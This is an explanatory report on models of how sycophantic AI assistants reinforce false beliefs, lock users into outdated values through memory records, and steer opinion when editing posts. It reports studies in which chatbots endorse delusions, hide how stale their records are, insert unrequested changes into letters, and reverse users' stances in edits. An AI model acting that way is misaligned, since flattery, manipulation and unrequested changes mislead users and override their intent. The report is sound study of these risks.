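An honest source can produce almost the same result if the user misreads it. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who receives impartial signals but, with some fixed probability, misreads a signal against their current view as supporting it. If signals are right 60% of the time, a false belief can last forever when the probability of misreading is above 1/6. The threshold is the same for the inventing assistant, because reversing one contrary signal in six has the same effect whether the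 assistant or the user does it. At a misreading probability of 0.5, 34% of people end up permanently certain of the wrong answer, close to the 31% in the illustration above. Rabin and Schrag expect similar results if people merely overlook contrary evidence.

It would therefore be hard to tell from users' beliefs alone whether the assistant or their own bias was responsible, but records of conversations can help. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs of people with delusional beliefs, many of them about sentient chatbots or pseudoscientific theories. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one without influence from chatbot to user. This supports the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues assume, at least among people with delusional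 beliefs, but does not show how often ordinary users enter such a loop.

### A landscape with two valleys

In the model of Chandra and colleagues, nothing stops a belief from growing stronger for ever. The single-user model of Ghosh and colleagues includes a pull back towards uncertainty. It describes belief by H, the log-odds of the false view, so H is positive when the user favours the falsehood and negative when she favours the accurate view. Without outside evidence, H changes at the rate

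aH + r₁(1 + e^(−H)) − r₂(1 + e^H)

Here r₁ is the rate at which the user would switch from the accurate view to the false one without any assistant, and r₂ is the rate at which she would switch back. The feedback strength, a, is the product of echo and taste for flattery. When a is zero, the probability of the false view settles at r₁/(r₁ + r₂).

Ghosh and colleagues picture a belief as moving through a landscape and settling in its valleys. Without feedback there is one valley. If both rates equal r, a second valley appears once the feedback strength exceeds 2r, the threshold from the previous section. A ridge at even odds separates the two. A user near the ridge may end up on either side, and a slight initial leaning can decide which. If r₁ is larger than r₂, the landscape tilts towards the false view.

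The valleys need not lie near certainty. If both rates are 0.5, for example, a feedback strength of 1.5 puts the false valley at a probability of 84%, and a strength of 2 puts it at 90%. Reaching 99% would take a strength of about 10.8, because the pull back grows exponentially with H while the feedback grows only in proportion to it. So although both models produce two camps, they differ in how confident a trapped user becomes.

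### How outside evidence lets a user escape

Evidence enters the equation as an extra term, −kμ, where μ is the average authenticity of the sources and k is the weight the user gives them. If both are positive, the term pushes her towards the accurate view. In the illustration with a feedback strength of 2, a push (kμ) of 0.5 lowers a trapped user's belief only from 90% to 87%. At about 0.9 the false valley disappears, and a push of 1 lowers the belief to 8%. If the evidence then stops, her belief settles at 10% rather than returning to 90%. A moderate amount of good evidence may therefore seem useless even when a little more would work.

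The evidence also varies at random around its average. Larger variation makes a user more likely to cross the ridge by chance, in either direction.

This route works only if the evidence is independent of the user's belief. Ghosh and colleagues' truthful but selective assistant, described earlier, blocks it by selecting evidence according to that belief. μ becomes −bH, where b measures how strongly the selection follows the user's belief, and two valleys appear once a + kb exceeds 2r. This assistant always finds support in proportion to the user's belief, whereas the factual assistant in Chandra and colleagues' model sometimes has nothing suitable to report, so accuracy offers some protection in that model.

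The models also differ on how much a warning helps. Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user by setting the taste for flattery close to zero, which assumes away that part of the feedback. They do not fit this or any other parameter to data. Chandra and colleagues let the user work out how much to trust the assistant, and find that she remains slightly vulnerable. People can evidently recognize validation without resisting it. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral, and some participants in earlier studies noticed the flattery and welcomed it.

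### One question and one source

Both models reduce belief to a single question with two answers. A user can only become more or less confident, whereas in a real conversation she can also adopt a compromise, split the question into parts or move on to a new and stranger claim. The assistant's tendency to validate also stays constant in both models, though *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which this tendency changes with the user's satisfaction.

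The results depend heavily on the even starting odds, which suit an open question better than the outlandish beliefs that motivated the work. With an inventing assistant and a validation rate of 0.5, an illustrative user who starts with 50% belief in the falsehood has a 31% chance of ending up certain of it. That chance falls to 0.4% if she starts at about 12%, and to roughly two in a million if she starts at about 1%. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates, and report that it leaves the comparisons between conditions unchanged. But to explain how someone comes to believe a very unlikely claim, the model would need an addition, such as a series of less extreme claims that each make the next one plausible.

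The lack of any other source is just as important. Suppose that after every reply the naive user also makes one honest observation elsewhere, as informative as an impartial reply. The inventing assistant's validating replies must then outweigh both these observations and its impartial replies, which doubles the validation rate needed for a lasting false belief from 1/6 to 1/3. With m honest observations per reply, the threshold is (1 + m)/6. Five observations per reply prevent a lasting false belief even if this assistant always validates, and two are enough against the factual assistant. These results assume that the user trusts the outside source as much as the assistant and interprets it without bias. They also assume that the source is independent of her, which may not be true of friends who hear her views and consult their own assistants.

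## What changes when users also influence one another?

People who consult an assistant also talk to friends, family and colleagues. One expectation is that these conversations correct errors the assistant has encouraged. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Technological folie à deux* that socially anxious people who come to prefer chatbots to human company lose opportunities for "reality testing". The opposite expectation is that conversations spread the errors, even to people who never use an assistant.

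### Averaging helps people whose errors differ

Both expectations can be right about the same conversation. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) starts from the identity that people's average squared error equals the squared error of the group's average opinion plus the variance of opinions. As an illustration, suppose the right answer is 0 and four people hold opinions of 0.9, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.5. Their average is 0.2, so the group's squared error is 0.04, the variance is 0.29 and people's average squared error is 0.33. If a persuasive member then brings everyone to 0.4, the group's squared error rises to 0.16, but people's average squared error falls by about half, also to 0.16, because the variance is now zero.

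Pilgrim and Becker also reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published datasets, in which people made numerical estimates before and after communicating. Opinions became more similar in 90% of the trials. Where no one had a privileged position in the network, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average got worse. In centralized networks whose average got worse, people who revised were no more likely to improve than to get worse.

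The same arithmetic applies to the naive users of the previous section. In one example, 31% of them ended up certain of the falsehood (−1) and 69% certain of the truth (1). If they all met and adopted their average opinion, 0.38, their average squared error would fall from 1.24 to 0.38. Only those who had been wrong would become more accurate, while the majority, who had been right, would become less accurate. If the assistant had led everyone to the same error, there would be no variance to remove, so averaging their opinions would not reduce the error.

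Who has influence also matters. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends jointly on how concentrated it is and how the initial estimates are distributed. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, prove that influence improves a group's average estimate if the more accurate members have more of it, though not too much more. This roughly means that accurate people should be well connected and hard to sway.

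### A network with a few teachers

*Teacher Knows It Best* (by Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, July 2026) builds these favourable conditions into a model of validating assistants. Each ordinary person follows the two-valley belief dynamics of the authors' single-user model, and is also drawn towards the beliefs of their contacts. Beliefs are again log-odds, positive when a person favours the falsehood. A small number of well-connected people are "teachers". They ignore everyone else and move towards the truth at a constant speed v, so that if they start at T₀, their belief after time t is

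T = T₀ − vt

A mean-field approximation reduces this network to one equation. It gives everyone the average number of contacts and replaces the beliefs of their ordinary contacts with the average belief of ordinary people, m. It also assumes that these people's beliefs are close enough together for the average person to behave like a single user at m. The result is

rate of change of m = h(m) + wq(T − m)

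Here h(m) is how fast a lone user with belief m would change their mind, given the assistant, their own wavering and any outside evidence. The social pull, w, is the pull per contact multiplied by the average number of contacts. The teachers' reach, q, is the share of all links that lead to a teacher. In a network where a few people have very many links, q can be much larger than the teachers' share of the population. By the paper's formula for one common type of network, the best-connected 5% of people have about 22% of the links.

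The influence of ordinary people on one another doesn't appear in this equation because it draws their beliefs together without moving the average, as each pull upward on one person is matched by a pull downward on another. Without teachers, m therefore follows the same equation as a lone user, and a population that starts in the false valley stays there however much its members talk. All the correction in this model comes from the teachers, who are assumed to move towards the truth. If they moved the other way, the same equation would describe popular people spreading a falsehood.

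### When the population tips

As the teachers move, they pull the false valley towards even odds and make it shallower. At some point the valley disappears, and the population slides into the accurate one. This is the tipping point. It can only occur if there are two valleys to begin with, which requires

C = (a − wq)/(2√(r₁r₂)) ≥ 1

As before, a is the strength of the assistant's feedback, r₁ the rate at which a user would switch to the false view unaided, and r₂ the rate of switching back. C compares the feedback, less the teachers' pull, with the users' own wavering. If both rates equal r and there is no outside evidence, the false valley disappears when the teachers' belief reaches

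T* = −(2r/(wq)) × [C arcosh(C) − √(C² − 1)]

where arcosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine, which has no real value below 1. The tipping time is the distance the teachers have to cover divided by their speed, (T₀ − T*)/v.

In one example, the rates are 0.5 and the feedback strength is 2, which puts the false valley at a probability of 90%. The social pull is 1, the teachers' reach is 20%, their speed is 0.2, and they start at 90% like everyone else. Then C is 1.8 and T* is −3.25, so the teachers must become about 96% confident in the truth, which takes 27 units of time. The valley is still at 77% just before it disappears. The population then takes some further time to fall to about 10%. If the teachers had stopped at 95% confidence in the truth, everyone else would have remained about 81% confident in the falsehood.

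The tipping-time formula fitted simulations of individual people well in networks with random links, networks where everyone has the same number of contacts, and networks where a few people have very many. In the last of these, the fit improved as the network grew. The formula was less accurate when contacts influenced one another very weakly, because people's beliefs were then no longer close together. It also failed for Watts–Strogatz networks, in which a person's contacts tend to know one another, as is common in friendship networks.

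### The printed example has no tipping point

In the paper's simulation, teachers rescue a population of 1,000, with a feedback strength of 1 and switching rates of 0.8 and 0.4. For these values 2√(r₁r₂) is 1.13, so C is at most 0.88, and the teachers' pull lowers it further. The simulation therefore does not meet the paper's own condition for a tipping point.

When C is below 1, the population has only one stable state. An illustrative calculation from the printed values, which include some outside evidence for the truth, puts that state at a 77% probability for the falsehood. Without the assistant it would be at 56%, because these users switch to the false view twice as readily as they switch back. Adding teachers therefore gradually moves this single state below 50%, rather than tipping the population from one stable state into another. If the teachers later changed their minds, the population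 would follow them back, whereas after a true tipping point it could stay in the accurate state.

The simulations that test the tipping-time formula must have used different values from the rescue example, since the formula has no real solution when C is below 1. With the example's switching rates, the feedback strength would have to exceed 1.13. But the paper gives the feedback strength and rates only for that example, so readers cannot repeat the test from the text alone. The single-user model by Ghosh and colleagues has suitable values, with a feedback strength of 2.5 and rates of 0.6 and 0.4, for which C would be about 2.6 without teachers. The derivation is therefore still valid, although the rescue example does not illustrate it. It is still unknown whether real users are above or below the threshold, because this paper doesn't estimate its parameters from data either.

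### Few fast teachers or many slow ones?

The paper's practical advice is to concentrate effort on a few very well-connected people who learn the truth quickly. It defines the budget B as reach times speed, qv, so halving the teachers' reach pays for doubling their speed. With this budget fixed, each unit of additional reach changes the tipping time by

(T₀ − m*)/B

where m* is the population's average belief at the tipping point. More reach is therefore harmful if the teachers start out more convinced of the falsehood than the population will be when it tips, and helpful if they start out less convinced.

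The paper limits its advice to teachers who start with a false belief, but that condition is not quite sufficient. In the illustration, m* is about 77% at a reach of 20%, so teachers who started with a 73% belief in the falsehood would tip the population sooner with more reach, up to about 46% of all links. The paper describes its rule as independent of the number of contacts, the strength of conformity and the switching rates, yet m* depends on all three. In the rescue example, the teachers already lean towards the truth, with log-odds of −0.5, or a 38% belief in the falsehood. With that start, the rule favours many slow teachers wherever a tipping point exists on the false side of even odds.

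The next table continues the illustration. Each column has a fixed budget, chosen so that teachers with a reach of 20% have a speed of 0.2.

| Teachers' reach | Tipping time: budget is reach × speed, start at 90% | Tipping time: budget is reach × speed, start at 38% | Tipping time: budget is reach × speed², start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 20 | 47 |
| 20% | 27 | 14 | 27 |
| 40% | 32 | 6 | 23 |

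The last column assumes that each further increase in speed uses more of the budget than the one before, as it might if people can only absorb evidence so fast. This assumption alone reverses the ranking, even for teachers who start in the false valley. Counting people instead of links against the budget would strengthen the paper's advice. A few popular teachers would then use even less of the budget, because reach grows more slowly than the number of teachers once the most popular people have joined. The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of budget, and the paper gives no evidence about what resources it takes to change a popular person's mind or to do it faster.

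Fast teachers also benefit because the model doesn't limit their certainty. In the first column, those with a reach of 5% must become so sure of the truth that they give the falsehood odds of about 1 in 19 million. Such certainty helps in the model because a contact's pull grows in proportion to the distance between beliefs, however large. If the teachers stopped at 99% confidence, they would need a reach of at least 15% in this illustration, however fast they were. Under bounded confidence, where people ignore views too far from their own, teachers who became much more certain than everyone else might have no influence.

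### When only some people use an assistant

Everyone except the teachers is exposed to the assistant in this model, but in reality many people don't use one. The three-force model from earlier in the report suggests that non-users would slow the growth of a common leaning but not stop it. Suppose the social pull is 0.035, validation adds 2% a round to a user's leaning, and there is no information term. A slight common leaning then doubles in 35 rounds if everyone uses the assistant, in about 55 if half the population does, and in about 186 if a tenth does. Non-users' leaning grows too, at roughly half the size of users'. This calculation is illustrative, and anchors could prevent the drift.

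Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, simulate a class in which only some students use an AI tool, though the tool does not validate their beliefs. Students estimate how good the tool is at their assignments. Its true proficiency is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each student assigns probabilities to 21 possible values. In every round, students who use the tool see a noisy score for its work and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, while the other students see no score. All students then compare beliefs, moving towards those of classmates they trust and away from those of classmates they distrust.

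In classes of ten where everyone trusts everyone, all students reach the right answer. Avoiders settle on it sooner than they do alone, typically after about 2,300 rounds instead of 10,000. A lone student takes longer because noisy scores keep disturbing their belief directly. In classes where everyone distrusts everyone, only 1,479 of 9,000 simulated students reached the right answer, and five of those were avoiders. Once one student has found the right answer, distrustful classmates are pushed away from it.

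A single stubborn student can also undo the benefits of trust. If one student permanently believes that the proficiency is 0.3, nobody else in a fully trusting class settles on any answer. Their beliefs waver between 0.3 and 0.8, even in a network of 1,000. A stubborn student who is right instead cuts the typical time to settle to about 43 rounds for avoiders and 110 for the user. A stubborn teacher whom every student trusts can also spread a wrong answer. In one simulation of a class of 100 with mixed trust and one user, adding such a teacher who believed in 0.3 raised the share of students who agreed with that value from 9% to 40%. As in the network model, the teacher's influence came from position rather than from being right.

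These results show how beliefs spread between users and non-users, but the tool's scores do not depend on what a student thinks. A validating assistant's responses would depend on the user's beliefs, so users could no longer give independent evidence to everyone else. The students also never start or stop using the tool. An extension of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* relaxes that assumption by making people less likely to use AI as their opinions move away from the middle.

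### Three routes to two camps

If a population with both assistants and social contact splits, the assistants may not be the cause. *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (Michaud and Jansson, 2026) compares three explanations. In the cultural route, people respond more to information that fits their current view. In the structural route, they mostly hear from their own group. In the mediated route, an AI system adapts each message to the person receiving it.

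The model tracks the average opinions of two groups on a scale from −1 to 1. To isolate the effect of mediated communication, Michaud and Jansson let both groups hear the same average of everyone's opinions. The AI blends that message with the receiver's own view, and the weight of that view is called the tailoring. The communication channel then amplifies the result by a factor called the gain, with a limit at the ends of the scale, and the receiver moves towards the amplified message. For example, if the groups stand at 0.2 and −0.2, the average is zero. With a tailoring of 0.6, the first group's message is 0.12, which a gain of 2 raises to about 0.24. This is more extreme than the group's own opinion, so the groups move apart. With a tailoring of 0.4, the amplified message is about 0.16, so the groups move closer together.

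Two opposed camps become possible when gain times tailoring exceeds 1, so with a gain of 2 the tailoring must exceed 0.5. As in the three-force model, the camps are fragile just above this threshold and collapse if even a small shift moves both groups in the same direction. They can withstand small shifts only when tailoring exceeds about 0.62, where the camps are at plus and minus 0.71. Both groups can still end up agreeing on one side, so the outcome depends on where they start.

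Like-minded contact, users' own bias and AI tailoring can combine to produce two camps. If like-minded contact preserves a fifth of the difference between the groups' messages, the tailoring needed for two camps falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Users' own bias can also replace tailoring. For two camps to form, half the strength of that bias plus gain times tailoring must exceed 1. Different combinations with the same total produce camps that are equally far apart but not equally resistant to a shift, so you cannot tell from the distance between camps what caused them. AI that rewrites messages before they are pooled cannot separate the groups in this model if both hear the same pooled messages.

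The results depend heavily on the gain. With a gain of 2 and no tailoring, both groups settle at about 0.96 on the same side, so tailoring is not what makes opinions extreme in this model. If the gain is 1 or less, tailoring cannot split the population. The message blends other people's views with the receiver's own, so it resembles a personalized summary of a debate more than a private conversation. Michaud and Jansson use no data, and their two fixed groups cannot represent a population that breaks into three camps or whose members change sides.

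*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) compares agreeable, neutral and disagreeing assistants in simulated discussion groups. Personalization increased the influence of the agreeable and disagreeing assistants. Neutral assistants had considerably more effect in like-minded groups than in mixed groups, probably because like-minded people would otherwise have reinforced one another's views.

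The teacher, student and two-group models all hold social contacts fixed, but the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that a validating assistant may weaken them. If the assistant halved the social pull in the teacher illustration, from 1 to 0.5, teachers with a reach of 20% would have to become 99.96% confident in the truth, instead of 96%, to tip the population.

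## What if the assistant keeps reflecting a user's past views?

In the models so far, the assistant responds to the user's current views, but an assistant with a memory also responds to past ones. If the user's values have changed and the memory is out of date, the assistant may draw the user back toward the old values. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this a temporal counterpoint to sycophancy, because the assistant gives too much weight to who the user has been rather than to what the user says now.

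Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind modelled the problem for a whole population in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July 2026.

### A thousand users and their records

The model follows 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, over 10,000 steps. A person's values are a point in a space of 60 dimensions, of which 40 concern the whole society and 20 concern only the person's subculture. Another point in that space, the "environment", represents the values that would serve people best under current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. People whose values are closer to it have higher utility, a score for how well they fit their circumstances.

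The assistant keeps a record M of the user's values V. In each step it replaces a fraction λ of the record, called the updating rate here, with the user's latest values:

new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

The record is therefore a running average in which older values count less and less. Four forces act on the user:

change in V = exploration + w(N − V) + α(M − V) + L(E − V)

Exploration is a small random change. N is the average of the user's contacts, and w is again the social pull. The assistant's pull, α, is what the paper calls alignment strength. The learning rate, L, sets how fast experience draws the user towards the environment, E. By default, the social pull and the learning rate are 0.05, and the assistant's pull and the updating rate are 0.1. Tomašev and his co-authors chose these values rather than estimating them from data.

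### The lag behind a moving environment

Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed v, and leave out exploration and neighbours. The user and the record eventually move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The record advances by λ(V − M) per step, so it must trail the user by v/λ. The assistant then pulls the user back by αv/λ in every step. To advance by v all the same, the user needs a forward pull of v + αv/λ from the environment. That pull is L times the user's lag, so

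lag = (v/L)(1 + α/λ)

At the default settings and a speed of 0.002 per step, the lag is 0.04 (20 steps) without the assistant's pull and 0.08 (40 steps) with it. If a step were a week, the user would be about nine months behind instead of under five. Utility falls only slightly, from about 0.993 to 0.980 by an illustrative calculation, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Neighbours do not shorten the average lag if everyone faces the same environment and contacts influence one another equally, because their effects on one another cancel out in the average. The same happened among ordinary people in the teacher model. When influence is unequal, outdated records held by a few very well-connected users slow the whole network far more than the same number in a random network.

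Tomašev and colleagues prove that, when the environment moves steadily, total error always rises with the strength of the assistant's pull toward the user's past views. The assumptions make this result almost inevitable, since the assistant has no information except the user's past and the environment is correct by definition. The proof also leaves out exploration. In simulations with a lot of exploration, a weak pull led to low utility because users wandered too much, so some pull toward past views can help.

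The error depends strongly on the assumption that the environment moves at a constant speed. In the simulations, the environment takes each step in a new random direction, and many of these steps cancel out. An illustrative calculation for a single user without exploration gives a typical distance from the environment of 0.0064 without the assistant's pull and 0.0085 with it. The pull therefore adds about a third to the error instead of doubling it, and both distances are far below 0.04. The paper presents the constant-speed lag as a minimum for random change too, but this holds only if the random steps are added to a steady trend.

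The lag can also slow the environment itself, if institutions follow public opinion. In an extension of the model, the environment moves towards the population's average values at a rate r, the responsiveness of institutions. Its long-run speed becomes

v / [1 + (r/L)(1 + α/λ)]

With a responsiveness of 0.05, for example, institutions move at half the speed that outside conditions would set, even if the assistant exerts no pull. With the default pull, they move at a third of that speed. The paper's term for this is "double stagnation".

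### Sudden changes and slow recovery

To simulate a shock, Tomašev and colleagues moved the environment by 0.8 all at once and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its previous level. Recovery took longer when the assistant's pull was stronger, because the record still described the old conditions. Recovery slowed most sharply when the pull was above 0.25 and the updating rate was below 0.1.

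The table shows this for one user at the default learning rate. The last column gives the time the user takes to cover 90% of the distance to the new environment.

| Assistant's pull | Updating rate | Steps behind a steadily moving environment | Steps to cover 90% after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 286 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 520 | about 1,260 |

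The second and third rows are almost the same, although the pull is five times as strong in the third. The ratio of the pull to the updating rate matters most.

In another simulation, the environment jumped by 1.5 at step 30 of 150. A population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the new environment, which the paper describes as trapped. If the updating rate was at its default, a single user with the stronger pull would still have had 37% of the distance to cover when the simulation ended. At least part of the trap may therefore be a slow recovery, and the run ended before it was complete.

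Real assistants probably don't have a single updating rate. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on six-month histories of simulated users, in which a life event changed a preference without the user saying so. Every model chose the outdated preference more often than it would have if its errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, by 22 and 11 percentage points, even though both already had all the relevant conversations.

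Whether an assistant notices that a fact has changed also depends on how the user asks. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that the best model noticed the change in 92% of the simpler cases when asked directly whether an old fact still held, but objected in only 30% when the question assumed the old fact was still true. Assistants thus seem to learn a change more quickly when users state it than when they imply it, at least for everyday facts and preferences.

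Sudden changes in preferences are not rare. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and compared six preferences before and after an event each person had planned. In 17.5% of cases, two to five of the six preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

### The trust trap and the missing link

Users in the DeepMind model can respond to an outdated assistant by using it less. The probability of use is

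P = e^(−γd²)

where d is the distance between the user's values and the record, and γ, which is 5 by default, is the user's sensitivity to that distance. The distance to the environment plays no part. If the user and the assistant are out of date together, they still agree, and the user keeps relying on it. The paper calls this the trust trap.

A stronger pull makes the trap harder to notice. In an illustrative calculation with the same jump of 1.5 and the default updating rate, a pull of 0.5 keeps use above 93% throughout, even while the user is still about 1.35 away from the new environment. With a pull of 0.1, use drops to about 71% for a while because the user moves away from the record faster.

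In the simulation model, using the assistant matters because people delegate tasks to it, and it carries them out according to its record of their past views instead of their present values. Yang tested something similar with real language models. A language model and a simulated executive discussed removing an employee over ten rounds, and the executive then asked for a letter that went against the position they had reached. Six models supplied the letter in 197 of 270 runs, ranging from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. Of those letters, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested. Without the earlier discussion, the five models Yang could test always supplied the letter.

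In a further experiment, people asked a scripted assistant for a letter cancelling an investment. In one condition it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 of the 60 people sent it. Eleven of them still gave cancellation as their final intention, so an outdated record can lead people to do something other than what they still want.

Sycophancy enters the DeepMind model through an index s, from 0 to just below 1, which reduces the distance that users perceive:

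P = e^(−γ(1−s)d²)

If the updating rate is only 0.005 and the environment moves at 0.002 per step, the record trails the user by 0.4. Use is then 45% with an index of 0 and 92% with an index of 0.9. Sycophancy means something different here than in the earlier models. The assistant hides how outdated its record is, without pushing the user further in any direction.

In the basic model, however, sycophancy cannot deepen anyone's attachment to past values. The pull on values is α(M − V) no matter how often the person consults the assistant, so the record pulls as strongly on someone who has almost stopped using the assistant as on someone who uses it all day. Tomašev and colleagues first write a more general rule in which the pull depends on use and on the user's susceptibility, but then hold both constant. Their discussion describes a loop in which agreement builds trust, trust raises use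 and use increases influence, but the simulations leave out the effect of use on influence.

Leaving out the probability of use changes the result. In the example with the slow record and the default pull, the user's lag is 0.84 at any sycophancy index. If the pull were multiplied by that probability, the lag would be 0.40 without sycophancy and 0.78 with an index of 0.9. The basic model would then overstate the harm from an assistant whose staleness users can see, and miss the harm sycophancy does by hiding that staleness. This calculation only illustrates what the missing step could do.

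The experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier support the claim that agreement increases use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies to AI assistants a theory from media research that people's views influence what they choose to consume, which in turn influences their views. Other experiences can weaken this process, so it does not always escalate. Whether it would here depends on how quickly users notice that their recorded views are outdated and how much influence the assistant loses when they use it less, neither of which the model tests.

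### Speed and destination

If the environment stops moving, the record eventually catches up with the user. M − V is then zero, so the assistant's pull disappears, however strong it was. "Lock-in" in the DeepMind model is in this case a delay, which may be long but is never permanent, and the user's final view is the same as it would have been without the assistant. In the three-force model, the assistant did change users' final views, because it pushed them beyond their current ones.

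This depends on the environment's pull. On a matter of taste or faith, experience may not push anyone towards a particular answer, so the learning rate could be zero. Suppose someone who has long stood at 0 moves to 0.6 after much thought, and only the assistant acts on them afterwards. The user and the record then meet at

(λV + αM)/(λ + α)

where V and M are their positions just after the change, 0.6 and 0. With the default settings the user ends at 0.3, so half the change is lost for good. With an updating rate of 0.02, the user ends at 0.1.

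The assistant also does not cause the collapse of subcultures in the model. In a fixed environment, two groups with ideal values of 1 and −1 settle at L/(L + 2w) and −L/(L + 2w), where w is the social pull. At the default settings, these are 0.33 and −0.33. The formula includes neither the assistant's pull nor its updating rate. As the social pull grows, both groups approach zero, which suits neither. In a simulation with ten groups, people formed distinct clusters when they regularly replaced their contacts with the ten people most similar to them, while random contacts blended the groups together.

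In two extensions, the assistant does contribute to the collapse. In one, the user sees the environment partly through the assistant. If the record replaces half of what the user would otherwise learn, the two groups settle at 0.2 and −0.2 instead of 0.33 and −0.33. In the other, the developer's values also influence every record. If these values are neutral and influence the record as strongly as the user does, even groups with no contact settle at 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and −1. These figures are illustrations from the paper's equations. A model trained on its users' beliefs could also lock in views across a population, but that process is separate from the influence of a person's own past views.

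### A remedy that needs the right answer

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant should loosen its pull while the user needs to adapt. In their rule, the pull changes at the rate

−ηα|V − E|² + κ(α₀ − α)

The first term weakens the pull when the user is far from the environment, and the second restores it towards its normal strength, α₀. The constants η and κ set the speed of each change. After a simulated shock, a fixed pull of 0.8 kept the user near the old values, while the adaptive pull let the user move away. Weakening the pull was not enough, because a record that updated slowly stayed near the old position and drew the user back once the pull recovered. The full remedy also raises the record's updating rate when the user is far from the environment.

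Because the rule uses the squared distance, it helps more after shocks than during gradual change. If the two constants are equal, the pull settles at half its normal strength at a distance of 1 but loses less than 1% of that strength at a distance of 0.08.

The greater difficulty is that the assistant must know E, the right values for current conditions. The paper acknowledges that a real system would need a substitute signal, and that the model does not distinguish beneficial change from harmful change. If a society were eroding its protections for human rights, the remedy would help users move away from their earlier values just when those values offered some resistance to the erosion.

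Hadfield (2025) suggests in *Alignment is social* that AI should follow the shared norms of human societies as they change. An assistant could observe these norms, but following them gives no protection when they get worse. If assistants also slow changes in public opinion, as in the double-stagnation extension, they partly shape the norms they observe.

Another approach is to ask whether the user would approve of the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why this is hard with the example of Bob, whom an assistant can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories before the change and always wants to see them afterwards. An assistant that serves his initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts out sceptical, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one. The same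 mathematics could describe a change that most people would welcome, so it can't be used on its own to decide whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the assistant should often do nothing.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting the assistant's influence instead of giving it a target. One limit is on how much people may regret the course of events, judged by the preferences they end up with. That test doesn't require a known environment, but the assistant may have shaped those preferences, so Kanwal and Tran also propose limits on manipulation.

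An assistant could avoid the question by updating faster for everyone. With an updating rate of 1, the lag in the default example falls from 0.08 to 0.044. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating might make the system oscillate. Faster updating would also make the assistant reflect whatever the user believed most recently, including a passing mistake, bringing back ordinary sycophancy. To avoid both problems, the assistant would have to tell passing wants from lasting values, which *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) says still needs significant research before it works reliably.

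## When do assistants make opinions converge instead?

A validating assistant pushes each user further in the direction they already lean. But many people use the same few language models, and if one model leans to one side of an issue, it nudges all its users that way. Like a broadcaster, the model can then bring together people whom validation would drive apart. This effect can also grow over time, because people pass on their changed opinions and developers train new models on what users write.

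### Edits that lean one way

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues, measures this kind of lean in AI editing of social media posts. The researchers gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked the models either to improve a post or to turn an argument into a post, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

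Most models shifted posts in the same direction on most topics. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, made posts more favourable to feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, but less favourable to atheism. Some edits reversed the writer's stance. For example, one sarcastic post had a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but the edited version had a hashtag for climate action. The table shows how often edits by Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed the stance.

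| Topic | Against became in favour: Gemma | Against became in favour: GPT | In favour became against: Gemma | In favour became against: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 19% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 15% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 21% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 1.6% | 22% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 3.6% | 19% | 1.5% |

The classifiers matched human labels for about 87% of the posts and 90% of the arguments, so some of these reversals are probably measurement errors. The main analysis excludes these reversals, since few users would publish a post that contradicts their own views, and still finds the lean.

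A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of how it will edit posts. The two were only moderately correlated (0.41), and on atheism the models expressed a positive view but edited posts in the opposite direction.

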